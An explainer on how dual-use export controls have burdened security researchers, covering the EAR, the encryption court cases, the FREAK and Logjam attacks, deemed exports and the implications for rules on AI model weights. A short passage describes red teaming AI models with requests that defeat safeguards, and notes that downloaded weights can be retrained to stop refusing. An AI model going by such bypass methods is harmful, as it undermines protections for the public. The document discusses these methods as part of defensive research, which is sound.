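# How Dual-Use Controls Have Hit Defensive Researchers, and What That Means for Rules on AI Model Weights

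## What are dual-use controls, and how can they catch defenders?

Dual-use export controls are laws that restrict the transfer abroad of goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and harmful uses. For example, prospectors use gravity meters to look for oil and ore, but a navy can use them to help a submarine find its position under water. Governments usually require exporters to ask permission rather than banning such trade outright, and decide based on what the item is, where it is going and who wants it.

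Many of the lists of controlled items come from agreements between states. For software, the important one is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body of about 40 states that dates from the mid-1990s. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that its members agree on common lists, but each decides how to put them into its own law, and none can veto another's exports. China and Israel were not members when the paper was written. The United States implements the lists mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

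Rules like these also apply to people who do protective work, such as programmers who write encryption software and companies that test networks for weaknesses. More recently, people have begun to ask whether the rules apply to AI safety researchers.

### How a control works

*Part 732* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the order of questions for exporters. An exporter first asks whether the EAR applies at all. It applies to nearly everything in the United States or of US origin, including ordinary goods, so being covered does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence.

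The exporter next classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Gravity meters, for example, come under ECCN 6A007 and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. An item that is within the EAR's scope but not on the list is classed as EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. For a listed item, the exporter checks the reasons for control against the destination in a table, the Country Chart. An X in the cell means that the exporter must apply for a licence and wait for a decision, unless a standing permission covers the export.

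Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, an "export" includes sending or taking an item out of the country "in any manner". Emailing a file abroad counts. The security company Rapid7 warned its customers in a 2015 set of questions and answers, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, that flying out with the file on a laptop counts too. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count, as a "deemed export".

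Two kinds of wording narrow these controls, and the difference between them matters a lot to researchers. One is an exclusion, which leaves something outside the rules altogether. *Part 734* excludes published information and software, as well as the results of fundamental research, which is research intended for publication and done without accepting secrecy restrictions. It also excludes some activities: storing unclassified technology on a foreign server is not an export if the technology is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets an approved standard and is not knowingly stored in an arms-embargoed country. Someone whose item and activity both fall outside the EAR has no obligations to BIS under it.

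A licence exception is weaker because the item stays under control and BIS can take the permission away. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines an exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise require a licence. Rapid7, which sells Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing networks by attacking them, said its customers relied on licence exceptions to carry such tools on business trips and to send them to their own offices overseas. A rule that BIS proposed in 2015 would have removed those exceptions, so a US company would have needed a licence to test its own foreign branch. Rapid7 had a commercial interest in keeping the exceptions, but the legal effect of removing them does not depend on that interest.

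### What a control can attach to

The gravity meter is an example of control by item: the government lists a thing, and the listing follows the thing wherever it goes.

End-user controls depend instead on who receives the item. The best known is the Entity List, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists people and organisations that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Even ordinary office software could need a licence if the buyer is on that list.

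Control by end use depends on what the recipient will do with an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre when the exporter knows that the centre will rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It excludes "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or posts, because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. BIS could evidently distinguish a harmless use from a worrying one on identical hardware, at least where the harmless use had a recognisable commercial form.

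Finally, a government can control an activity. The US export control statute directs the President to regulate what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) recounts. An American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme may need a licence even if everything they hand over comes from public textbooks, because the exclusion for published material doesn't cover the act of helping.

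The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses the term "catch-all" in its training slides for controls that require a licence for particular users or uses, even when the item's own classification would not. An exporter whose item is not on the control list therefore still has to check the customer and the intended use.

### Why defenders hold attack tools

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in an industrial controller made by a German company and suspects that an outsider could use it to take over the machine. A written description may not persuade the company, because many bugs look dangerous but turn out to be harmless. As Ruohonen and Kimppa note, the best demonstration is a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that proves the flaw is real by using it. The researcher writes one, tests it on a spare controller and emails it to the company's security team. The team can then reproduce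 the problem and later check that the repair works.

An attacker's program could be nearly identical to the researcher's, perhaps differing only in the last step, where it stops the machine instead of displaying a message. Nothing in the code shows why its author wrote it, so a control list that describes software by its function will tend to cover both versions.

The researcher's email is an export because it sends code out of the country. If no entry on the list covers the code, it is classified as EAR99 and the email to Germany probably needs no licence. But an entry may cover it. In 2015 Rapid7 wrote that most exploits contained encryption, to avoid detection and to communicate, and that this alone brought them under the separate encryption rules. If the vendor were on the Entity List, even code that no entry covers could need a licence.

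Posting an exploit on a public website can free it from the EAR under the exclusion for published material, but sending it privately to the one company able to repair the flaw does not count as publication. For exploits containing encryption, Rapid7 interpreted the rules to mean that the only way to avoid needing a licence was to make the code public and notify the government of its location. Researchers commonly report flaws in private first because publishing a working exploit before a repair exists also gives it to attackers.

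The exclusion for fundamental research does not clearly protect the researcher either. It covers results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A researcher who has promised the German company to stay silent until the repair is ready has arguably accepted a restriction, and under *Part 734* such results qualify again only once the restriction has ended. A paid contract requiring permanent secrecy would make the exclusion even harder to claim.

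### How a rule burdens the researcher

The most obvious burden is outright refusal, which can be the default for a whole category of tools. In connection with the 2015 proposal, BIS indicated that it would apply a "presumption of denial" to tools with "zero-day" exploit capabilities, meaning that it would refuse licenses for them by default. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has had no time to repair, such as the one the researcher in Ohio has found.

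Delay can do much of the same damage. While an application waits, the controller stays unrepaired in every factory that uses it. Some recent evidence suggests that licences can take a long time. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites an August 2026 survey in which many members of the US-China Business Council reported long waits for licences to sell to China. Because these are companies' own accounts of commercial sales to the most sensitive large market, they don't show how long a licence to send a bug report to Germany would take.

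Dual-use controls also impose a legal burden, most of which probably comes before anyone opens the application form. The exporter has to classify the item correctly, and an honest mistake does not remove the duty to hold a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that its standard application takes 29.7 minutes, which seems a poor measure of the full burden. Unlike a large company, a lone researcher or doctoral student generally has no staff to handle this work, and the help on offer may be shrinking. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that penalties are rising while official training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise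 describes a bureau that focuses on enforcement and engages less with industry.

Uncertainty about what the controls cover burdens even people who never need a licence. Ruohonen and Kimppa regard vagueness as typical of export controls and argue that small changes in terminology can have large effects. Their main example is the 2013 Wassenaar entry on intrusion software (roughly, software that evades or defeats a device's protections). A researcher in doubt may ask BIS to classify an item, and BIS must answer, but under *Part 734* nobody may rely on the classification as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR. The rules can also change quickly, because the export control statute lets BIS make some changes without first inviting public comment.

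Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful work because they fear breaking a rule. The researcher might not write the exploit, or might send a vague warning that the company ignores, or pick a different subject. An employer might keep foreign staff off a project to be safe. This burden is the hardest to measure, because a person who never applies for a licence does not appear in the licensing figures. The evidence has to come from surveys and testimony, often from people who already oppose the rule.

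These burdens need different remedies. Faster licensing shortens delays but doesn't help a student who cannot tell whether the rule applies. A broad exclusion removes the need for a licence, but only for researchers who can be confident that it covers them.

### The same problem in AI

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes them as the parameters that encode the model's intelligence. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and train it further, for instance to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

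An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell hosted access, which means users send their requests to the developer's servers. The developer can then watch for misuse, block certain requests or close an account. It cannot do any of this when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own machine.

US controls have covered both model weights and hosted access. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced the rule that contained it, and the November 2026 chip rule deleted the entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restriction on hosted access came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign access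 to two new models from the American company Anthropic (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The department had lifted the restriction by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Two kinds of defensive work depend on this access. The first is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually by reading or altering its internal activity while it runs. A researcher might look for the internal pattern that accompanies a false answer, then suppress it and see whether the answer changes. Ordinary hosted access gives researchers only the finished text, so they generally need the weights or a special arrangement with the developer to do this work.

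Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find and fix its failures. With an AI model, that often means writing requests that trick it into giving help it should refuse. Testers can often do this with hosted access alone. But a request that reliably defeats a model's safeguards is much like the exploit for the German controller, because the developer needs to see it and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could use it too.

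### The case for asking first

Some transfers do help abusers. Ruohonen and Kimppa trace the 2013 control on intrusion software to a series of cases in the early 2010s in which governments used surveillance technology to oppress people. Human rights groups strongly influenced the decision to add it, even though human rights activists had almost universally defended the free exchange of encryption. Support for controls has therefore not come only from security officials.

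The argument for controlling advanced computing is more of a forecast. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that powerful models could help foreign states develop weapons of mass destruction or run coordinated cyber-espionage. Acting on a forecast is reasonable because a government that waits for proof of such harm may act too late, but it also makes the control's benefit harder to check.

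Some transfers also cannot be undone. A court can fine an exporter afterwards, but a foreign engineer who has learned a design will still know it, and a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them. This is the best argument for requiring permission in advance. The argument is much weaker for hosted access, which the developer can cut off at any time, although users keep whatever they have already learned or made with the model.

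Requiring permission in advance protects little, however, if the recipient can get the same thing elsewhere. Of the companies reporting delays in the US-China Business Council survey, 82 percent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary. Companies that want fewer controls have an incentive to say this, but the same reasoning applies to software flaws. A capable attacker may find the fault in the German controller without help from anyone in Ohio, and in that case a licence requirement delays only the repair.

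## What did encryption export rules do to researchers, and what ended the trouble?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and hospitals depend on it today, but in the decades after the Second World War its customers were nearly all governments and armies, and the United States listed it as a weapon. When civilian researchers began studying it in the 1970s, they found that publishing a program could count as exporting arms.

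### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled encryption through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also covered tanks and body armour. The list of munitions included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whether or not it had a military use.

Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why the munitions label mattered. A munitions licence covered a particular product for a particular customer and took weeks or months to get. Officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy the same thing in another country, whereas for dual-use goods they were supposed to consider foreign supply. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, and criticized the controls.

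No key length separates civilian from military encryption, because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a military secret. Officials at first tried to separate the two by strength, which is usually measured by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could crack a 40-bit message in about a month.

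It is hard to say how much the export rules hurt researchers. A federal grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann, the programmer who wrote the email encryption program PGP, for more than a year before dropping the case. Another programmer told a court that the State Department had found him in violation for posting an encryption program on the internet. But Diffie and Landau write that most researchers ignored the law. Three people went to court instead.

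### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book contains many pages of source code, the human-readable form of a program, which usually has to be compiled into another form before a computer can run it. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. According to correspondence published by the digital rights group EFF, the department reasoned that the disk put each program in its own file, ready to compile. Karn lost two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

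By his own account in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn chose the book and the disk to challenge the rules. He was not trying to finish a piece of research, so his case is a clean test of the distinction between book and disk but weak evidence that the rules made researchers lose work.

Karn lost in the trial court. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what belongs on the munitions list. On Karn's constitutional claims, Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to source code. He found that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Courts judge such "content-neutral" rules fairly leniently, requiring that they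 serve an important government interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

Karn objected that the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey refused to weigh this because he regarded the harm from spreading encryption as a foreign policy question for the President. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The distinction was thin in practice, since MIT Press had printed the code of PGP in a typeface suited to scanning, and the government never challenged that book.

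The case produced no final ruling on the constitutional question. The government changed the rules while Karn's appeal was pending, and in *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without deciding that question.

### Bernstein: publishing a cipher

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to show to other cryptographers as a paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. It exempted the paper only in June 1995, four months after he sued.

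Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The arms rules did not control one-way hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the result. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could build a cipher around such a function, and Snuffle showed how. The department classed his code as a munition even though it left out the hash function and so could not encrypt anything as it stood.

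In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged that department's rules too and won again in 1997. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one.

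The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to a person. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea exactly enough for colleagues to test it. She did not accept that code loses its protection as speech because a computer can also use it. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this could hardly entitle the government to license speech.

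Her ruling did not give anyone a general right to export code. It turned on how the licensing scheme worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and no narrower standard guided them. Fletcher then compared the procedure with the safeguards that the Supreme Court had set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case:

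- A licensing decision must come within a short, fixed time. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but after a referral there was no deadline at all. Nor was there a firm one for internal appeals.
- A refused applicant must have quick access to a court. The export rules ruled out judicial review of the final decision.
- The censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. The judges did not decide whether this applied to encryption, since the scheme had already failed on the other two.

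The court took no position on object code, which would matter for any free-speech claim about model weights. It also noted that the government had not tried to show that publication would directly and immediately harm national security, one of the few grounds that can justify a prior restraint.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that the rules were aimed at what encryption products did, since most people who export encryption code want to use it and the rules also covered hardware. He thought Bernstein might well have a good claim about his own work but should not be able to invalidate the whole scheme. His argument about function is reasonable for commercial software but fits Snuffle less well, because Snuffle could not encrypt.

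Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion. The opinion that people most often cite for the idea that code is speech therefore has no binding force. The government changed the rules again before the rehearing took place, and the court sent the case back. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too burdensome, but the trial judge held in 2003 that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

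### Junger: teaching with code

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The rules defined posting them online as an export. He also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to the class, according to *Junger v. Daley*, an account by the ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers represented him.

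In 1997 Junger, a law professor, asked the Commerce Department to classify five programs, and it found that four were controlled. It also told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if the text contained controlled code. Karn had mocked this same distinction between paper and electronic copies.

The trial court ruled against Junger because it thought encryption code was mainly functional. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

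The Sixth Circuit also accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange of code, but said the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. Richey had used much the same test in Karn's case but accepted the President's judgment as sufficient. How much a researcher gains from calling code speech depends heavily on which approach a judge takes. The Sixth Circuit never applied its standard to the evidence, because new rules had taken effect by then and it told the trial court to consider those first.

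### How the rules changed

The first fix was to move civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), Executive Order 13026, set the terms for the move. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) carried it out on 30 December and kept only cryptography designed or adapted for military applications on the munitions list.

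The change was smaller for researchers than it sounds. The order exempted encryption products from the provisions that would have made officials consider whether foreigners could already get the same product. It also required that encryption software not count as "technology", on the ground that the government controlled it for its "functional capacity" and not for any information in it. Under Clinton's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996), posting code online was an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers abroad. The Ninth Circuit noted that the exclusions for published software and fundamental research did not apply to encryption software, so Bernstein faced stricter rules than he would have with almost any other kind of program. The move didn't help Karn either, because the Commerce Department also refused to let him export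 his disk.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) eased the restrictions with a rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*. It let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers nearly everywhere, generally after a single technical review. They could also sell widely sold "retail" products to government customers. American companies no longer needed a licence for foreign employees working on encryption in the United States.

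A licence exception let anyone post publicly available source code without prior review, as long as they told the bureau where it was. Code that was free to read but needed a paid licence for commercial use could go online on the same terms, though selling such a licence to a foreign customer still required approval. Karn let his case lapse, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

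Diffie and Landau were less satisfied. They suspected that even the duty to notify might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and they saw little point in it, since intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. The requirement stayed in place for another two decades. By 2021 the regulations did not apply to published encryption source code once the publisher had given notice, and in March of that year BIS dropped the notice requirement for most such code. It remains for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published. The 2021 rule also ended some reporting requirements for makers of mass-market products.

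Military cryptography remains on the munitions list, and unpublished software with strong encryption remains on the dual-use list, though it is usually exported under licence exceptions. The relief for source code applies only to published code, so it doesn't help the researcher in Ohio, who sends the exploit privately.

### The cost of export-grade encryption

The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where they did not formally apply. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building one version with strong encryption for the home market and another with weak encryption for export was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

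Some of that weakness was still in place in 2015. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol that protects web traffic had included "export-grade" modes, which used 512-bit keys when a browser and a server first agreed on a secret. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit kind and must be much longer to be safe.) Modern browsers did not request these modes, but many servers still offered them.

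Researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK in March 2015. An attacker positioned between browser and server altered the browser's opening message to request the export mode. The server sent back a weak key, and browsers with a certain bug accepted it without having asked for it. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Because many servers reused the same weak key, breaking it once let an attacker read many connections. Internet scans showed that about 5 million of the 14 million web servers with browser-trusted certificates, or 36.7 percent, were vulnerable.

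David Adrian and colleagues published a related attack, Logjam, two months later. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it did not need a browser bug. The server's signature did not cover the choice of mode, so the browser could not tell that someone had changed it. After a week of preparatory calculations for one widely used 512-bit prime number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 percent relied on a single prime. This exposed 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

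Nobody had needed export-grade modes since 2000. But switching them off might have cut off customers with old browsers, and leaving them on seemed harmless as long as no modern browser would choose them. These scans counted servers that an attacker could have exploited, but they don't show how often anyone did. FREAK also depended on a programming mistake unrelated to export law, though without the export rules there would have been no export-grade mode for an attacker to exploit.

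### Why the government gave way

The government defended the controls as a way to protect its ability to eavesdrop. William Lowell, the State Department official in charge of arms licensing, told the courts that encryption had long hidden foreign military communications and could also hide those of terrorists and drug smugglers. Diffie and Landau, though critics of the controls, explain how they could help with interception. Equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, but if many do, even weakly, the recordings pile up and the useful ones get lost. Controls could therefore help the NSA by keeping encryption rare, which partly answers the objection that serious adversaries could get it elsewhere. Diffie and Landau think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

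Outsiders could not check how much intelligence the export controls saved, because the evidence was classified. The best independent judgment came from a panel that the National Research Council convened at Congress's request. Thirteen of its sixteen experts had security clearances, and many were former officials. The panel nevertheless concluded in 1996 that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and recommended loosening the controls. The Clinton administration did not follow the advice at the time.

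Commercial interests were probably the main reason the government changed its mind. The internet created a mass market for encryption, and by 1999 a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for President and wanted support from Silicon Valley, announced the new policy that September. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a statute that would have limited its discretion. The government was also a large customer for software and could not buy secure products off the shelf if its export rules discouraged companies from making them.

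Litigation mattered too, mainly for researchers. Gore made his announcement while Bernstein's appeal victory still stood, and Diffie and Landau report that the government feared losing in the Supreme Court. But none of the three plaintiffs sought the right to sell retail products to foreign companies, which was much of what the 2000 rule granted. Their lawsuits were closer to the rule's special treatment of public source code, although open-source programming was making that code very hard to control anyway. A loose group of volunteers in several countries has no single exporter to license, and foreign programmers could add encryption to an American program after it left the country.

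Foreign availability had little direct effect in court or under the 1996 order, both of which set it aside. It influenced policy through competition between governments. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of its encryption controls on trade among its members and with close partners, which Ruohonen and Kimppa regard as the practical end of the old regime. Within weeks the United States dropped its licence requirement for the same countries. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2002), BIS then freed mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits for export after a 30-day review.

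The attacks of 11 September 2001 could have reversed these changes. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

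## When does sharing knowledge with a foreign colleague count as an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, teaching a controlled process to an engineer from India counts as an export to India, even if both people are in the United States. The encryption rule of 2000 let American companies employ foreign programmers on encryption work without a licence. For many other controlled technologies, an employer or university still needs permission before teaching them to a foreign colleague.

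The reasoning behind the deemed export rule is that a foreign colleague who learns something in the United States can easily take the knowledge home. According to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a review for the Secretary of Commerce, the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control groups with such a rule. The others relied largely on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual property protections to manage that risk.

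### What counts as a release

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734), a deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. "Technology" roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use an item.

A release can be a conversation, an email or a look at a piece of equipment. Looking at equipment counts only if it reveals controlled technology or source code, so walking a visitor past a closed machine is probably not a release, but opening it and explaining the parts may be. Giving someone a password can also require permission if the person sharing it knows it will open controlled files. Being able to reach files that are still properly encrypted is not a release.

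The rule leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program. A foreign student at an American university can therefore run a controlled program in the lab without a licence, though reading its source code might require one. Sending the compiled program to their home country would still be an ordinary export. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to control what people learn, since running a program usually teaches much less about its design than reading the source. It is hard to apply to model weights, which people can run but can hardly read, yet the January 2025 rule listed them as technology.

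Encryption source code has its own definition of "export", which covers sending the code abroad or giving it to a foreign embassy but does not mention sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same building. Encryption technology, such as unpublished design know-how, has no special definition of "export".

### Whose nationality counts

The rule's term "foreign person" excludes US permanent residents, who hold green cards, and certain protected people, such as those with asylum. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces an older version of the text that explicitly states both exemptions. In guidance to employers, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a company needed no deemed-export licence to share controlled technology with a newly hired permanent resident.

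When the rule applies to a foreign colleague, the licence requirement depends on their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a British citizen counts as British. *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security notice that settled a dispute over the rule, justifies this on the grounds that becoming a citizen or permanent resident is a deliberate act that shows allegiance to the new country, whereas nobody chooses where to be born.

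This rule is simple for a university to apply, but it is a crude test of loyalty. The advisory committee pointed out that it treats someone who moved to Britain as a baby the same as someone who became British last year. The committee wanted officials to also consider a person's country of birth, past residences and activities. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had proposed in 2004 to use country of birth alone. Almost everyone who commented opposed the proposal, and some companies feared it would make them break anti-discrimination laws.

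The separate rules on military technology are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. In a laboratory that works under both sets of rules, a colleague can need permission under one and not the other.

### What the two research exclusions protect

Most university researchers never apply for a deemed-export licence because their work falls under one of two exclusions. The "published" exclusion covers technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. It also lets authors send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, if they intend the contents to become public once a journal accepts it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations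 (2011), a scientist could send such a paper to a foreign journal without a licence even if exports in that field needed one to every country except Canada. The other exclusion covers what students learn in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory.

The fundamental-research exclusion goes back to a Cold War argument about Soviet spying on universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open research had contributed little. In 1985, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189 (*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development.

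NSDD-189 made it policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded work, the government was supposed to classify it, and agencies had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. A scientist would then know at the start whether the work was secret.

The promise had an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control law is a statute, so the exception was broad. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. Part 734 now gives researchers firmer protection because it puts the exclusion in the regulations themselves. That exclusion also covers mathematics and isn't limited to universities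 or federal grants, so a company laboratory can qualify if it is free to publish and intends to.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology that someone gives the researcher for the work. It also depends on freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a paper to protect a patent, if this delays publication only temporarily, or to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's own secrets. The exclusion doesn't apply while a sponsor can block publication for other reasons, or if the researcher decides to keep the results proprietary.

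Institutions add their own caution. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells staff they cannot use the exclusion if they have accepted limits on the research team's citizenship, or if a sponsor or the government must approve publication.

### A student and a company secret

Suppose a doctoral student from India, on a student visa at an American university, looks for security flaws in radio chips. An American chipmaker likes her work and offers her supervisor its unpublished designs under a confidentiality agreement. The designs fall under an entry on the control list that requires a licence for export to India.

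The student is a foreign person, and letting her read the designs would be a release. The company keeps them secret, so the exclusion for published material doesn't apply. Part 734 also treats material as published when its owner submits it to people doing fundamental research and intends to make it public, but the confidentiality agreement rules that out.

Her plan to publish her thesis exempts her findings from export controls, but not the designs, because they are an input to her research. Unless a licence exception applies, she needs a licence before she opens the file. She wouldn't need one if she had a green card or if the designs were on the company's public website.

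Now suppose she gets the licence and finds a flaw. If the chipmaker sponsors the project and may check her paper only for its own design secrets, her findings remain outside the regulations and she can discuss them with anyone in the lab. If the agreement instead lets the company veto the paper because the flaw is embarrassing, her findings are no longer excluded. Explaining them to a Chinese student in the lab could then require a separate licence, depending on how the regulations classify them.

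The university could avoid this by giving the designs only to American students, which is probably the easiest choice for a short project.

### The dispute over the word "and"

Laboratories also worried about their equipment. The regulations control technology for the "use" of some listed machines, and define use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The inspector general wanted to replace the "and" with "or", so that any one of these activities would count as use. Teaching a foreign student just to operate a controlled instrument could then have required a licence, even if all the student's results were fundamental research.

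The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments in March 2005 and received 311, including submissions from 88 academic institutions. Many commenters said the change would turn routine laboratory work into a licensing matter. They also objected that the inspector general had found no case in which controlled "use" technology had passed illegally to a foreign national. Their own evidence was incomplete, because although many reported how many foreigners they employed, BIS noted that they generally did not say how many of their machines the change would affect.

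The bureau kept the "and" in May 2006 and confirmed that a licence is required only when all six activities are present. It explained that the definition came from Cold War fears of reverse engineering, since someone who knows how to do all six might be able to copy or improve the machine, while someone who can only operate it usually can't. Changing the word would have added many licence applications "without a corresponding benefit to national security".

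The advisory committee later found an obvious weakness in this, since two people working together could learn all six activities between them, three each, without either needing a licence. The committee still recommended keeping the "and" unless the government replaced the whole system, because that reading was largely why almost all recent university research had escaped licensing. Some companies told BIS that they had been reading the "and" as "or", so they had presumably been applying for licences they did not need.

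### Why so few people apply

BIS set up the advisory committee in response to the 2005 comments. Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and its members included a former deputy director of the CIA as well as university administrators. They had no obvious reason to be soft on security, yet they concluded unanimously that the rule no longer worked and that BIS needed an entirely new approach, mainly because foreigners could get most of the knowledge the rule covered from other countries.

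The Deemed Export Advisory Committee reported only about 900 applications a year for deemed export licences. BIS approved about 85 percent and returned most of the rest without a decision, often because the applicant didn't need a licence or had left something out. It rejected between one and nine a year over the most recent five years. Three companies submitted 54 percent of the recently processed applications.

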